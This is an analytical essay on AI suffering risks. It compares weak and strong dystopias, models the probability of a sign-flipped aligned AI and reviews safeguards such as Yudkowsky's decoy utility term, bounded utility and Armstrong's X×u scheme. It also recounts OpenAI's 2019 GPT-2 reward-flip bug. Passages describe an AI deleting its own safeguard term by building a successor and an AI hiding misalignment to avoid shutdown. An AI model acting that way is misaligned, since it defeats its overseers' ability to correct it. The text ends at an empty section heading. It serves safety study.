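# Weak and strong dystopias: which kind of suffering risk from advanced AI is more probable, and what follows for priorities

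## What weak and strong dystopias are, and how to tell them apart

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will hold suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Writers on s-risks mostly connect them with superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Such a system could settle other stars and run vast numbers of minds on computers, and if those minds fared badly, the harm would be unprecedented in scale.

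Alignment is the task of making an AI pursue what its makers want, or what people would want on reflection. A misaligned AI has different goals. In the scenario that AI safety researchers discuss most, the AI is indifferent to people and kills them while using the Earth's resources for something else. That would be an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2002 as an event that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential.

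*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that some outcomes would be worse than extinction, which most of that discussion treats as the worst case. It cites a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being incontinent, bedridden or dependent on a feeding tube as worse than death. The survey is weak evidence, because the patients may have only imagined these conditions. Voluntary euthanasia is stronger evidence, because people in such conditions have actually chosen to die. If one life can be worse than no life, a civilisation can be worse than no civilisation, and that civilisation could be very large. The paper quotes estimates that allow for 10²⁵ minds around a single star and the settlement of tens of millions of galaxies.

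Most of those minds would have to run on computers, and nobody knows whether digital minds could feel anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says only that some theories of consciousness allow it and that philosophers disagree about it.

Futures worse than nothing can still differ enormously in how bad they are. A weak dystopia is a future worse than an empty universe but short of the worst that could happen. An example is a galaxy full of people whose lives are not quite worth living. A strong dystopia is about as bad as physics permits, such as a galaxy rebuilt for torture. People often confuse the question of which one advanced AI is more likely to bring about with the question of whether either is likely at all.

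### What counts as an s-risk

Sotala and Gloor place s-risks on a chart adapted from Bostrom. One axis is scope, personal or global, and the other is severity, which runs from endurable through terminal to hellish. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a death is personal and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, extinction is global and terminal, and s-risks are global and hellish. Bostrom's chart also had a hellish column, but he put no concrete outcome in it.

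They then separate three kinds of outcome:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population suffers hellishly at some point in time, and the population is so large that this fraction alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, people whose lives consist mostly of suffering outnumber, at some point in time, the people whose lives are mostly happy.
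- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the miserable outnumber the happy even when one counts everybody who will ever live.

A single future can fit more than one of these descriptions, and different moral views judge them differently. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and suffering and weigh them equally, would want to avoid an astronomical or a net suffering outcome, but Sotala and Gloor expect that they might accept one for the sake of a still larger amount of happiness later. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, there is no such compensation. It comes closest to what "worse than an empty universe" means, although it is defined by the number of lives and leaves out how bad each one is.

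The threshold for "astronomical" also varies. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) requires the suffering to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, so he does not consider factory farming an s-risk that has already come true, despite its scale. The current version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) uses a relative definition, under which the suffering must be significant compared with the future suffering that one expects and could do something about. The same event can therefore be an s-risk under one forecast but too small to count under a more pessimistic one.

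All these definitions concern only the amount of suffering in the future. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, adding 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones would count as an s-risk, though the future as a whole might still be very good. An s-risk is therefore not the same as a dystopia, and a large s-risk can occur in a future that most people would call a utopia.

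### The seven bins

The terms "weak dystopia" and "strong dystopia" come from a scale of good and bad futures set out in 2022 by Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The scale sorts outcomes for the part of the universe that people could in principle reach before cosmic expansion or the defended borders of an alien civilisation stopped them. Soares then gave odds for the categories in several scenarios. The right-hand columns below show his odds, converted into percentages, for the scenario in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens take over.

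| Bin | What falls in it | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value comes about | 10 | 13.7% |
| Weak Utopia | More than 5% of the value is lost, but the result is at least as good as a universe of glorious, merely human civilisations | 50 | 68.5% |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as a universe of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 2 | 2.7% |
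| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good, no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 | 6.8% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 6.8% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of a Strong Dystopia | 1 | 1.4% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | ~0 | under 0.5% |

Soares gave a weak dystopia 1 part in 73 here, or about 1.4%. That figure applies to a scenario without superintelligence, so it is not the chance that AI produces a weak dystopia. Soares did not find the scenario plausible, because he thought humans without superintelligence would probably lose the universe to aliens or alien-built AI. He gave them only a 20% chance of keeping control. He also called all his numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff".

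He expected misaligned AI to produce a future with much less value, but also with less risk of suffering. He thought the default result would be a universe of tiny molecular squiggles, or some other structure that happens to score well by the AI's goals, with no conscious beings. That outcome falls under Unconscious Meh, the category that also includes extinction. He reached this view because he believed that goals that emerge from training a system to be clever have little reason to overlap with human ones, and that consciousness is an accident of human evolutionary history that engineers would be unlikely to repeat. He put about 90% on the claim that, among hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He expected the worst non-human outcomes to come from conscious aliens, because creatures that evolved to feel are more likely to have goals about feelings.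 His argument about consciousness covers only the AI itself, not the minds that an unfeeling AI might create for its own purposes, and the dispute over indifferent AIs is mostly about those minds.

Soares gave a strong dystopia a probability of "~0" in every scenario he considered, whether humans, aliens or a misaligned AI end up in charge. By "~0" he meant more than 0% and less than 0.5%. In his commentary he stressed that a bad future is far from the worst one. An alien species whose rule would be worse than nothing is still nowhere near a species that strives for the exact opposite of what humans value. That is a fair point, but "~0" does not mean never, and the difference matters a lot when the outcome is as bad as physically possible. In the scenario without superintelligence, for example, his table would allow a 0.4% chance of a strong dystopia and a 1.4% chance of a weak one, in which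 case strong dystopias would make up more than a fifth of the total probability of dystopia.

In May 2023, the scale came up in an argument about s-risks on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The question *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* prompted the argument. The person asking thought that preventing s-risks from AI should be the top priority of the time, ahead of alignment, and guessed that there was a 0.1% to 10% chance of an s-risk occurring between then and shortly after the arrival of superintelligence.

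According to one reply that applied the seven bins, most possible s-risks are weak dystopias, because a strong dystopia would mainly come from extremely successful alignment followed by a sign flip, an error that makes a system minimise what it was meant to maximise. On this view, the chance of a literal worst-case hell, or anything very close to it, is therefore negligible. Weak dystopias are also unlikely compared with extinction, since few of the goals an AI might end up with would be best served by keeping humans around.

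The person who had asked objected that this was a weak claim, since people can fear s-risks without fearing that the whole reachable universe will become the worst possible hell. The worry behind the question started at a far smaller scale, with what Sotala and Gloor call astronomical or net suffering outcomes. The two were partly addressing different questions. The reply ranks one kind of dystopia above another, and that ranking could be correct whether the chance of an s-risk is 0.1%, 10%, or anywhere in between.

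### Sorting a future by intensity, share and sign

Much of the confusion goes away if one describes a future by three separate measures before choosing a bin for it.

Intensity is how bad things are for each sufferer. Total suffering can be astronomical without being intense if there are enough sufferers. Suppose that people in a very large civilisation prefer to keep some ordinary pain, as a warning signal or because a life without any seems flat to them. Their combined pain could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, even though none of them finds it unbearable. The same total concentrated in fewer minds could be torture. Intensity may also be able to exceed what human experience suggests, since Sotala and Gloor point out that future technology could create states of mind worse than any that present-day biology allows.

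Share is the fraction of reachable resources (matter, energy, computing power) that goes into suffering. A strong dystopia needs both measures near their maximum. Extreme torture on only one planet does not come close, because the rest of the universe could have been just as bad.

Sign is whether the total is worse than nothing. It depends on what else exists and on how much happiness a person thinks is needed to make up for a given amount of suffering, a ratio the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a normative exchange rate.

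These definitions can classify the same future differently. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ minds, of whom 0.01% suffer badly while the rest live good lives. That makes 10¹¹ sufferers, about as many as all the humans who have ever been born. This can be an s-risk on the relative definition, if one expected little suffering otherwise. It probably isn't on Baumann's, because farming already puts tens of billions of animals a year through miserable conditions, and he does not count that as large enough. If there were instead 10²⁵ minds, the number in the estimate for a single star, the same 0.01% would be 10²¹ sufferers, ten billion times as many, and this would be an s-risk on either of the absolute definitions.

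The larger population has not changed the sign at all. Call the total number of minds N, the fraction who suffer f, and the number of good lives that it takes to make up for one bad life k. The value of the whole, counted in good lives, is

N × [(1 − f) − k × f]

and it falls below zero only if k is greater than (1 − f) / f. With f at 0.01%, that means a k of 9,999 or more. Sotala and Gloor use a simple calculus in which a happy life counts +1 and an unhappy one −1, so that k is 1, and on that calculus the future is overwhelmingly good. It would probably belong in Pretty Good or Weak Utopia, s-risk and all.

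Some people do have a k above 9,999. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* accepts one second of extreme suffering in exchange for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 1 to 300 million, though it warns that the ratio varies widely between imagined cases. At that ratio, the future with 0.01% sufferers is a dystopia by a huge margin. The Center on Long-Term Risk's case, with 10²⁵ unhappy beings among 10³⁵ happy ones, is still positive on balance, because k would have to exceed ten billion to make it a dystopia. Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, which is one of several suffering-focused intuitions that Sotala and Gloor describe. For them, both futures are dystopias if the suffering in them is as bad as torture.

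This affects every estimate of how probable a weak dystopia is. Bensinger and Soares left "good" and "bad" to the reader's considered values, so Soares's 1 in 73 reflects his own. Two people could agree on every fact about what will happen and still give very different probabilities for a weak dystopia, because they draw the zero line in different places. Such disagreements barely affect what counts as a strong dystopia, because nearly everyone would recognise a universe given over to the worst possible suffering.

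The next table shows the three measures for five futures. Its figures are based on a reachable universe of ten million galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, so one star is one part in 10¹⁸.

| Future | Intensity | Share | Worse than nothing? | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of minds suffer badly, the rest flourish | High | Tiny | Only if k is above 9,999 | Pretty Good or Weak Utopia for most people, Weak Dystopia for some |
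| Everyone's life is slightly worse than not existing | Low | Nearly all | Yes | Weak Dystopia |
| Torture of 10²⁵ minds around one star, no life elsewhere | Extreme | One part in 10¹⁸ | Yes | Weak Dystopia |
| Torture across half of the universe, no life elsewhere | Extreme | Half | Yes | Weak Dystopia |
| All resources go into the worst suffering possible | Maximal | All | Yes | Strong Dystopia |

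### How suffering comes about is a separate question

Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching a goal produces suffering, and whoever pursues the goal does not care or will not give up efficiency for a kinder method. Factory farming is his small-scale example. His future cases include learning systems that rely on something like pain, simulations of sentient minds for research or for predicting what rivals will do, and entertainment whose victims can actually suffer.

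Agential s-risks come from agents who want to cause harm, whether out of sadism, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge, or who threaten harm to make an opponent yield. Powerful people with malevolent personalities make these risks worse. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals, for example, go hungry, fall ill and get eaten without anyone having arranged it. Such suffering would be a natural s-risk if it were common on many planets, but if humans spread it by taking wildlife to other planets, Baumann would call it an incidental s-risk.

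A strong dystopia more or less requires something that aims at badness. An AI that pursues some other goal spends its resources on that goal, so suffering as a by-product would reach the physical maximum only by an extraordinary coincidence. The same goes for suffering in nature, since evolution selects for reproduction and pain is one of its means. But plenty of deliberate harm falls far short of a strong dystopia. A sadist with a single planet is an agential danger, but if the rest of the universe is empty, the result is a weak dystopia, as is a universe of slightly unhappy people.

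Baumann doesn't say how likely or severe each type is, except that natural s-risks seem less worrying than the others. He offers his scenarios as informed guesses and says that together they might be only a small part of all s-risks, most of which nobody has thought of yet. That makes it harder to support any claim about what "most s-risks" are like, whether the claim favors weak or strong dystopias.

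### Two mistakes with the word "weak"

"Weak" means that a dystopia is far from the physical limit, but it may still be a horror beyond anything in history. The third future in the table contains 10²⁵ tortured minds, a hundred trillion for every human ever born, and it counts as weak because one star is such a small part of what could have gone the same way. The label doesn't measure how a future compares with the Second World War or a factory farm, so it is a mistake to take "most s-risks are only weak dystopias" as reassurance.

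The other mistake is to think weak dystopias are more likely just because their definition covers a wider range of outcomes. On a scale where the empty universe is 0 and the worst possible universe is −100, a strong dystopia has to be "about as bad as physically possible". The definition gives no figure for "about", but Strong Utopia starts at 95% of the best possible universe. If we use the same threshold here, strong dystopias run from −95 to −100 and weak dystopias cover everything else below zero. Someone who knows nothing about AI and spreads their belief evenly over the scale would then conclude that a dystopia is 19 times as likely to be weak as strong.

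Their case is even stronger if they think the size of a disaster is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude, a natural assumption when it could fill anything from one star to 10¹⁸ of them and we don't know which. Then only about 1 dystopia in 800 is strong. Both this figure and the previous one result from how wide a range of sizes counts as strong, and neither depends on facts about alignment, sign flips or what an AI would want.

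The claim that most s-risks are weak rather than strong dystopias is very probably true, partly because the definitions make it hard for the claim to be false. It could still be false if some mechanism, such as a sign flip, pushes outcomes towards the extreme end. But the claim is little guide to how much suffering to expect, because a future at −0.001 and a future at −90 are both consistent with it.

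The LessWrong reply went further than the ranking by dismissing worst-case hell together with "the immediate surrounding possibilities". Some of those possibilities lie inside the weak bin, at −90 or −80, and no definition makes them improbable. Ruling them out requires examining how an AI, or the people who control one, might come to aim at suffering and have the means to produce it on a large scale.

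## Estimating the chance that an aligned AI is sign-flipped

The LessWrong reply that dismissed worst-case hell gave a reason simple enough to put numbers on. Besides extreme success at alignment and a sign flip, this route to a strong dystopia has a third condition: an architecture that does not resist flips. Since all three have to hold, the probability of the route is a product:

P = a × r × f

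- a is the chance that alignment succeeds to an extreme degree.
- r is the chance that an AI aligned this well has no protection against a flip.
- f is the chance that such an unprotected AI flips, and that nobody corrects it before it is too powerful to stop.

The reply gave no figures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 0.2, r is 0.3 and f is 0.001. Then

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.00006

which is about 1 in 17,000. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and a reasonable person could defend others that make the result a hundred times larger or smaller. The product is still useful, because it separates the parts of the argument that matter a lot from those that hardly matter.

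### Why hell would take good alignment

*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (Ruthenis, 2022), a LessWrong post, explains why the worst future would require success at alignment. It treats alignment as the job of writing human preferences into an AI bit by bit, and better tools let people write more bits. A request for a perfect world would take many thousands of bits because what people value is complicated. Requesting hell would take about as many, since it is the same request with the sign changed.

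On this view, tools good enough to build a hell would almost certainly be good enough to build a utopia. With worse tools, the AI would end up with more or less random goals and kill everyone quickly. People could therefore build a suffering-maximiser by accident only within a very narrow range of technical ability.

If a goal takes n bits to specify, an AI with random goals has about 1 chance in 2ⁿ of having that goal. With n at 1,000, far below what Ruthenis has in mind, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. But once people have specified the goal correctly, flipping the one bit that sets its sign would turn the best future into the worst. The mirror argument therefore rules out hell by blind chance, but it also shows why a sign flip would be so dangerous.

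Getting most of the bits right isn't enough, because a superintelligence would push its goal to the extreme. Suppose an AI learns human values from people's ratings of ordinary situations. The future that scores highest by those values may be something no rater imagined, such as a molecular pattern that happens to score well without being valuable. The lowest-scoring future is likely to be just as strange. If the sign of such an AI's goal were flipped, it would fill the universe with low-scoring junk, killing everyone without torturing anyone.

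A participant in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a 2020 LessWrong discussion, also argued that an AI without a correct description of what people value would use them as fuel and building material whether or not its sign was flipped. The flip would therefore matter only if everything else about the AI were nearly perfect.

The mirror argument is weak, though, in claiming that hell and utopia take the same number of bits to describe. A good future has to get many things right together, such as freedom, friendship, variety and the absence of pain, while a terrible future may need only an accurate idea of agony. Finding the exact minimum of everything people value would still take the full description, but if most of the badness of the worst futures comes from the intensity of the suffering, an AI could get close with a much shorter one. If describing agony took 200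 bits, random goals would still hit it only about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. But an AI would only need to know what suffering is, rather than be extremely well aligned, to be dangerous when flipped.

A commenter on the post disputed a different premise, that an AI's goals come out random unless somebody writes them in. An AI trained on human text and other human data might absorb much of what people value without anyone having learned how to encode it, an idea known as alignment by default. Ruthenis conceded the point but noted that even the post that introduced the idea put its chance at about 10% at best, which the commenter considered too pessimistic. If the commenter is right, *a* is larger than the mirror argument suggests. The commenter also doubted that people could give such an AI any goal they liked. If they can't, flipping a sign might not produce an AI that pursues the opposite values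 either.

### Which factor the result depends on

The next table starts from the illustrative product and changes one factor at a time. The ranges are also illustrative and are meant to be wide enough to include most views someone might seriously hold.

| Factor | Range | Resulting probability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: alignment succeeds to an extreme degree | 0.01 to 0.9 | 0.000003 to 0.00027 | 90-fold |
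| r: no protection against flips | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.00001 to 0.00018 | 18-fold |
| f: the sign flips and stays flipped | 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.00000006 to 0.0006 | 10,000-fold |

Even if alignment were certain to succeed and certain to come without protection, the result would rise only to 0.001, about 17 times the starting figure. But people who have thought about the flip factor, f, disagree about it by several orders of magnitude, and whether a strong dystopia by this route is unlikely or negligible depends almost entirely on f.

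One participant in the 2020 discussion estimated a less than one in a million chance that an AI trained from scratch on the negative of its intended objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed a problem. Another first estimated roughly 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but after reading the case for the lower number, reduced this to about 1 in 30,000.

These figures estimate different quantities. The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the flip has already happened and covers only the failure to notice it. With a and r as above, P would then be below 1 in 17 million even if every project made the mistake. The 1 in 30,000 figure is an estimate for the whole catastrophe, so it should be compared with P, not f. It is within a factor of two of the illustrative product, and with the same a and r it implies an f of about 1 in 1,800. Both figures are guesses by forum participants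 and are not based on a count of failures.

The participant who argued for the lower number had accidentally trained systems on a flipped objective many times, and they had failed to learn. This participant argued that if one did learn, it would misbehave openly while it was still weak, and people would switch it off. It could not fake good behaviour at that stage, because the skills needed for deception take time to train. The more worried participant replied that an AI might learn faster than expected, the people in charge might be grossly negligent, or training might skip the stage at which the system is misaligned but still stupid.

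That last possibility deserves more weight now than it got in 2020. Developers today usually train a model on huge amounts of text before applying rewards, so a flipped reward would reach a system that already knows a lot. The one-in-a-million figure was explicitly for an AI that starts as a blank slate. The same participant accepted that a flip could do harm if people gave a goal to an AI that was already very capable, but seriously doubted that AI would develop that way. Current practice is somewhere between these two cases, so the figure doesn't apply to it.

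Flips can also happen after testing. One can split the flip factor into two parts:

f = b × m + d

where b is the chance of a flip during training, m the chance that nobody catches it, and d the chance of a flip after the last test. With b at 0.1 and m at one in a million, training contributes only 0.0000001. An f of 0.001 would then have to come almost entirely from d.

Anirandis, the pseudonymous user who started the 2020 discussion, came to share this view, worrying less about errors before deployment and more about those after it, which no earlier test would catch. A cosmic ray could change a bit in memory, or an AI could make a mistake while designing its successor. The writer Gwern gave a more mundane example, in which a programmer reverses the meaning of a yes/no setting in a database but forgets to update the programs that read it, so a system that is still learning starts working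 against its own target.

There is good reason to think d is small as well. An aligned superintelligence would have a strong motive to guard its goals, since few things could be worse by those goals than a flip. It could keep several copies of its values, compare them constantly and halt if they differed. Most of the danger would therefore fall between the last human test and when the AI can protect itself. Nobody knows the rate of flips or the length of this interval, but if flips happen at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, d is about 0.001 for an interval of ten years and about 0.000008 for an interval of one month.

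### Why the three factors are not independent

The product is correct only if r describes AIs that people have already aligned extremely well, and f describes those of them that are unprotected. Using general figures for software projects would be a mistake, because a team able to align a superintelligence would probably also test for flips and design against them.

Suppose that two kinds of team are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, with these invented numbers:

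| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| r | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| f | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.000002 | 0.00016 |

The true probability is the average of the two products, 0.000081. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives 0.21 × 0.425 × 0.00505, or about 0.00045, which is more than five times too high. The error comes from ignoring the correlation between skill at alignment and protection against flips.

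Nearly 99% of the risk in this example comes from the careless team, even though it almost never succeeds at alignment. If alignment by default is real and the careless team succeeds 30% of the time, the product of its factors rises to 0.0024 and the overall probability to 0.0012, fifteen times its earlier value. The shortcut now gives about 0.00075, which is too low. Treating the factors as independent can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, depending on whether careless teams can achieve alignment with little effort.

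In 2020, two participants in a discussion disagreed about whether teams would take precautions. The more worried one thought that sign errors were ordinary bugs and that an extra hour or so of reading the code could have prevented a known case. The other replied that the people worried about flips would not be the ones writing the code, and that lecturing machine learning researchers about them would mostly convince the researchers that concern about AI risk was crazy.

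Success at alignment can also make a sign flip more dangerous. If a team aligns its AI by giving it a complete description of human values, a flipped version would have all the information it needs to find the worst future. An AI with a narrow job and little knowledge of human values would have much less of that information if it were flipped.

### What can flip, and what each flip would do

Machine learning programs use scores such as losses, which they minimize, and rewards, which they maximize. Both are numbers, so software will accept one in place of the other without an error. A complex AI contains many places where a plus could become a minus, but most of them don't affect the direction of its final goal.

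Some sign errors produce the opposite of what the designers wanted, while others produce something else. A forum's comment ranking is a rough analogy. If the forum sorts its comments in the wrong order, the worst ones appear at the top. If it instead counts each upvote as a point against a comment, the top comments are ones that hardly anyone has voted on.

| What flips | What the AI then does | Likely outcome |
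|---|---|---|
| The whole utility function of a fully aligned AI | Pursues the future that people would rate worst | Strong dystopia |
| Only the learned human values, while an added safety term keeps its sign | Pursues the worst future within the limits of the safety term | Strong dystopia |
| The training reward, from the start | Fails to learn, or misbehaves while still weak | A failed training run |
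| The direction of updates from human feedback | Moves further from human values with every correction | Usually junk goals and extinction, possibly worse |
| The bonus for trying new strategies | Avoids anything new | An AI that stalls |
| The rule that keeps the learned values open to correction | Freezes an early, crude version and maximises it | Extinction |
| One component, such as the value of avoiding pain | Keeps most human values but seeks pain | Weak dystopia, perhaps a severe one |

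The utility function in the top row is a rule that scores every possible future, and the AI acts to get the highest score it can. Only the first two rows lead reliably to a strong dystopia, and both assume nearly complete alignment. This is good evidence that a randomly chosen sign error would be far more likely to break an AI or kill everyone than to create a strong dystopia. It is much weaker evidence about how often the first two errors would occur, because listing other kinds of error doesn't make those two any rarer.

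The bottom row is an awkward case because an AI that cares about people enough to keep them alive, but counts their pain as a benefit, might produce enormous suffering without coming near the physical limit. Anirandis raised the possibility of such a local flip in 2020. It may be hard to cause by accident, because a trained neural network spreads what it has learned over a huge number of parameters, and there may be no single bit that determines whether the AI treats pain as good or bad.

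### Keeping the design away from hell

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the worry about flips into a design principle. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) defines a hyperexistential risk as any AI whose outcome is worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI's design should be far from every design that carries such a risk. An AI that maximises V, the exact function that scores futures by human values, violates this principle because one small change would make it maximise −V. An extortionist who learned the minimum of V would also know what to threaten.

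He considers a simple repair, which is to give the AI the utility function

U = V + W

where W is a decoy. It declares that the worst thing in the world is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it. To see how this would work, let V run from −100 for the worst possible future through 0 for an empty universe to 100 for the best. Let W subtract 1,000 points for a universe full of these papers and proportionally less for fewer of them. An AI with the correct sign builds the best future, makes no papers and scores 100. If its sign flips, it maximises −V − W. Torture everywhere would earn it 100 points, but papers everywhere earn 1,000, so it covers the universe in paper. Everyone dies, and the outcome is no worse than paperclips.

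The penalty has to grow with the number of sheets of paper. If only the first sheet counted, the flipped AI would write one, gain 1,000 points and devote the rest of the universe to torture.

Yudkowsky then explains why the repair fails even when W has the right form. A capable AI would realise that people would make these papers only because its utility function names them. It would conclude that the best way to prevent them is to build a successor without W. That successor would have no decoy to protect V. He suggests that W could instead name an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would not prevent that event, so the AI would have less reason to delete it. The designers would also have to set the weights so that the AI spent only a little effort on preventing the event and did not neglect V.

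Anirandis found that the decoy can fail even if the AI keeps W, because it works only when the whole of U flips. If the error affects V alone, the AI maximises −V + W. Torture everywhere then scores 100 points and papers everywhere scores −1,000, so the AI produces torture rather than papers. This kind of partial flip is quite plausible in an AI that learns its values from people, since the learned part would probably be a separate network that keeps changing in response to human input. Putting the decoy inside that network would help if the entire network flipped, but a smaller error inside it could still leave the decoy unaffected.

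Another proposal from these forum discussions is to bound the AI's utility below at zero, so that it maximises max(V, 0). An empty universe would score 0, and nothing could score lower. A sign-flipped version would seek the lowest score, but extinction and torture would both score 0, so it would gain nothing by keeping people alive to suffer. Adding 100 to every score instead would not help, because torture would still score lower than extinction.

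The protection also depends on where the floor is applied. If the AI first learns V and then applies the floor as a separate step, flipping the sign of V alone gives max(−V, 0), which is highest in the worst possible future. The floor protects against this error only if the learned values themselves treat every outcome worse than death as equal to death.

Yudkowsky's preferred solution comes close to that. He would not give an early AI a full picture of human values. It would do limited tasks and avoid any large effect that its operators had not approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label. Such an AI would lack the information to identify a hellish outcome, whichever signs flipped. He admits that some simple error might still lead it back to V, but thinks the design would be much further from disaster.

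He doesn't ask for the same distance from extinction, because he thinks that is impossible. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. People can only prevent the errors. Far fewer possible outcomes are hells than extinctions, so people can stay well away from hells.

Two readers on Arbital, which hosted the article, raised good objections. One pointed out that an AI that cannot tell extinction from hell would not care which happened if it had to choose, and would not grant a dying patient's plea to end their pain. The other doubted that anyone could teach an AI what people value without teaching it what they disvalue, since learning that people value being free of pain requires comparing that state with being in pain. Both objections also apply to the floor at zero.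 Either safeguard against a flip makes the AI less able to prevent hells that have other causes.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a cleverer arrangement, which Anirandis quoted in 2020. Let the utility function u run from 0 to 1, and let X be some trivial feature of the world that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. The AI maximises X × u. Normally it sets X to 1 and builds the best world. If the sign of the product flips, it sets X to −1 and builds the same world. The design also works if u becomes −u, since the AI can again set X to −1. But if the error swaps the labels for good and bad, so that the AI learns 1 − u, it does best by setting X to 1 and making u as small as possible. Each of these designs lowers r for some flips and not for others, so an architecture's resistance to sign flips depends on the kind of flip.

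### What the product leaves out

The product estimates the chance of a strong dystopia through one route only. It would be a good estimate of the total chance only if a sign flip were practically the only way to get an AI that minimises what people value, which is doubtful.

Ruthenis limits the mirror argument to technical failures. People with working alignment tools could deliberately aim an AI at something monstrous without any sign flip, and an AI might also carry out cruelty as a threat. The participant in the 2020 discussion who put the chance of a one-bit flip near zero made an exception for AI modeled on humans, such as uploaded brains that evolve under harsh selection. They thought disaster might be nearly certain in that scenario, because a human mind is the design closest to a mind that tortures humans. How much this adds to the total risk depends on whether anyone builds AI that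 way, and most current AI development doesn't involve copying brains. Still, the combined probability of several routes can be much larger than a product carefully calculated for one of them.

The three-condition argument also omits near-worst futures, because they count as weak dystopias. With the threshold for a strong dystopia again at −95, suppose there is a 0.2 chance that alignment is exact enough for a flip to take the future past it. Suppose there is another 0.2 chance that alignment is slightly worse, so that a flip would land between −50 and −95. With the same r and f, these near-worst futures also have a probability of 0.00006, and they would account for about three-quarters as much expected badness as the strong dystopias.

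A limit on resources has the same effect. If a perfectly aligned AI flips but other AIs or aliens hold half of the reachable universe and leave it empty, the outcome cannot be worse than −50, so it is not counted.

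## Checking the sign-flip estimate against real training runs

Our estimate of the flip factor, f, has so far been based on guesses by forum participants, but real training runs also provide some evidence. OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly made well-behaved chatbots malicious with a small amount of narrow training.

### The reversed reward of 2019

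OpenAI made the error while training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to write text that people liked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the method. People picked the best of four continuations of a passage. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score any text, and GPT-2 then learned by trial and error to write text that scored highly. After 5,000 such comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

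A model that cares only about the score ends up writing gibberish that happens to score well. To prevent this, the training maximised

R = r − β × D

where r is the score, D measures how far the model has drifted from the original GPT-2, and β sets how much the drift counts.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce nonsense, because reversing all of R turns the penalty on drift into a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The paper's account is brief, and its result makes sense only if the two reversals of the penalty cancelled out, so that the model maximised −r − β × D. Training therefore pushed the model towards the lowest-scoring text that still read like natural English.

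That text was sexually explicit, because OpenAI had instructed its labellers to rate such content very low. GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which stops a production line, so that any labeller could halt a faulty run.

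A small calculation shows why a sign flip can have such a large effect on a model that can already write. The best strategy under R multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(r/β), and a flipped reward changes this to e^(−r/β). Suppose that β is 1, ordinary text scores 0, explicit text scores −10, and the original model writes explicit text once in 1,000 tries. Training with the correct sign reduces this to about once in 22 million, while training with the wrong sign raises it to 96% of the output. GPT-2 could already write explicit text, so the flip only had to make it more common. Strengthening the penalty by raising β to 5 would keep explicit text below 1% of the output, even with the wrong sign.

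This case fits poorly with the argument that an AI trained on a flipped reward would fail to learn. That argument assumed the AI had no prior training, but GPT-2 had already learned to write from a large collection of web text. The case also resembles the partial flip that defeats Yudkowsky's decoy, in which the learned values change sign and a separate term does not. The model misbehaved openly while it was still weak, but nobody who understood the problem was awake to switch it off.

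However, the team found the bug before it could matter, and a text generator of that size could hardly have done much damage. In the formula f = b × m + d, the case shows that b, the chance of a flip during training, isn't negligible even at a leading laboratory. We learn little from it about m, the chance that nobody catches the flip, when the AI can hide it, and nothing about flips after the last test. We also can't estimate a rate from it, because nobody has counted the training runs without such a bug or the bugs that developers never published.

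Even a clean sign flip trains a model toward the opposite of whatever the training measured. With the sign flipped, GPT-2 learned to produce the text that OpenAI had instructed raters to score lowest, which was explicit text and has no particular connection with suffering.

### Malicious answers from a narrow task

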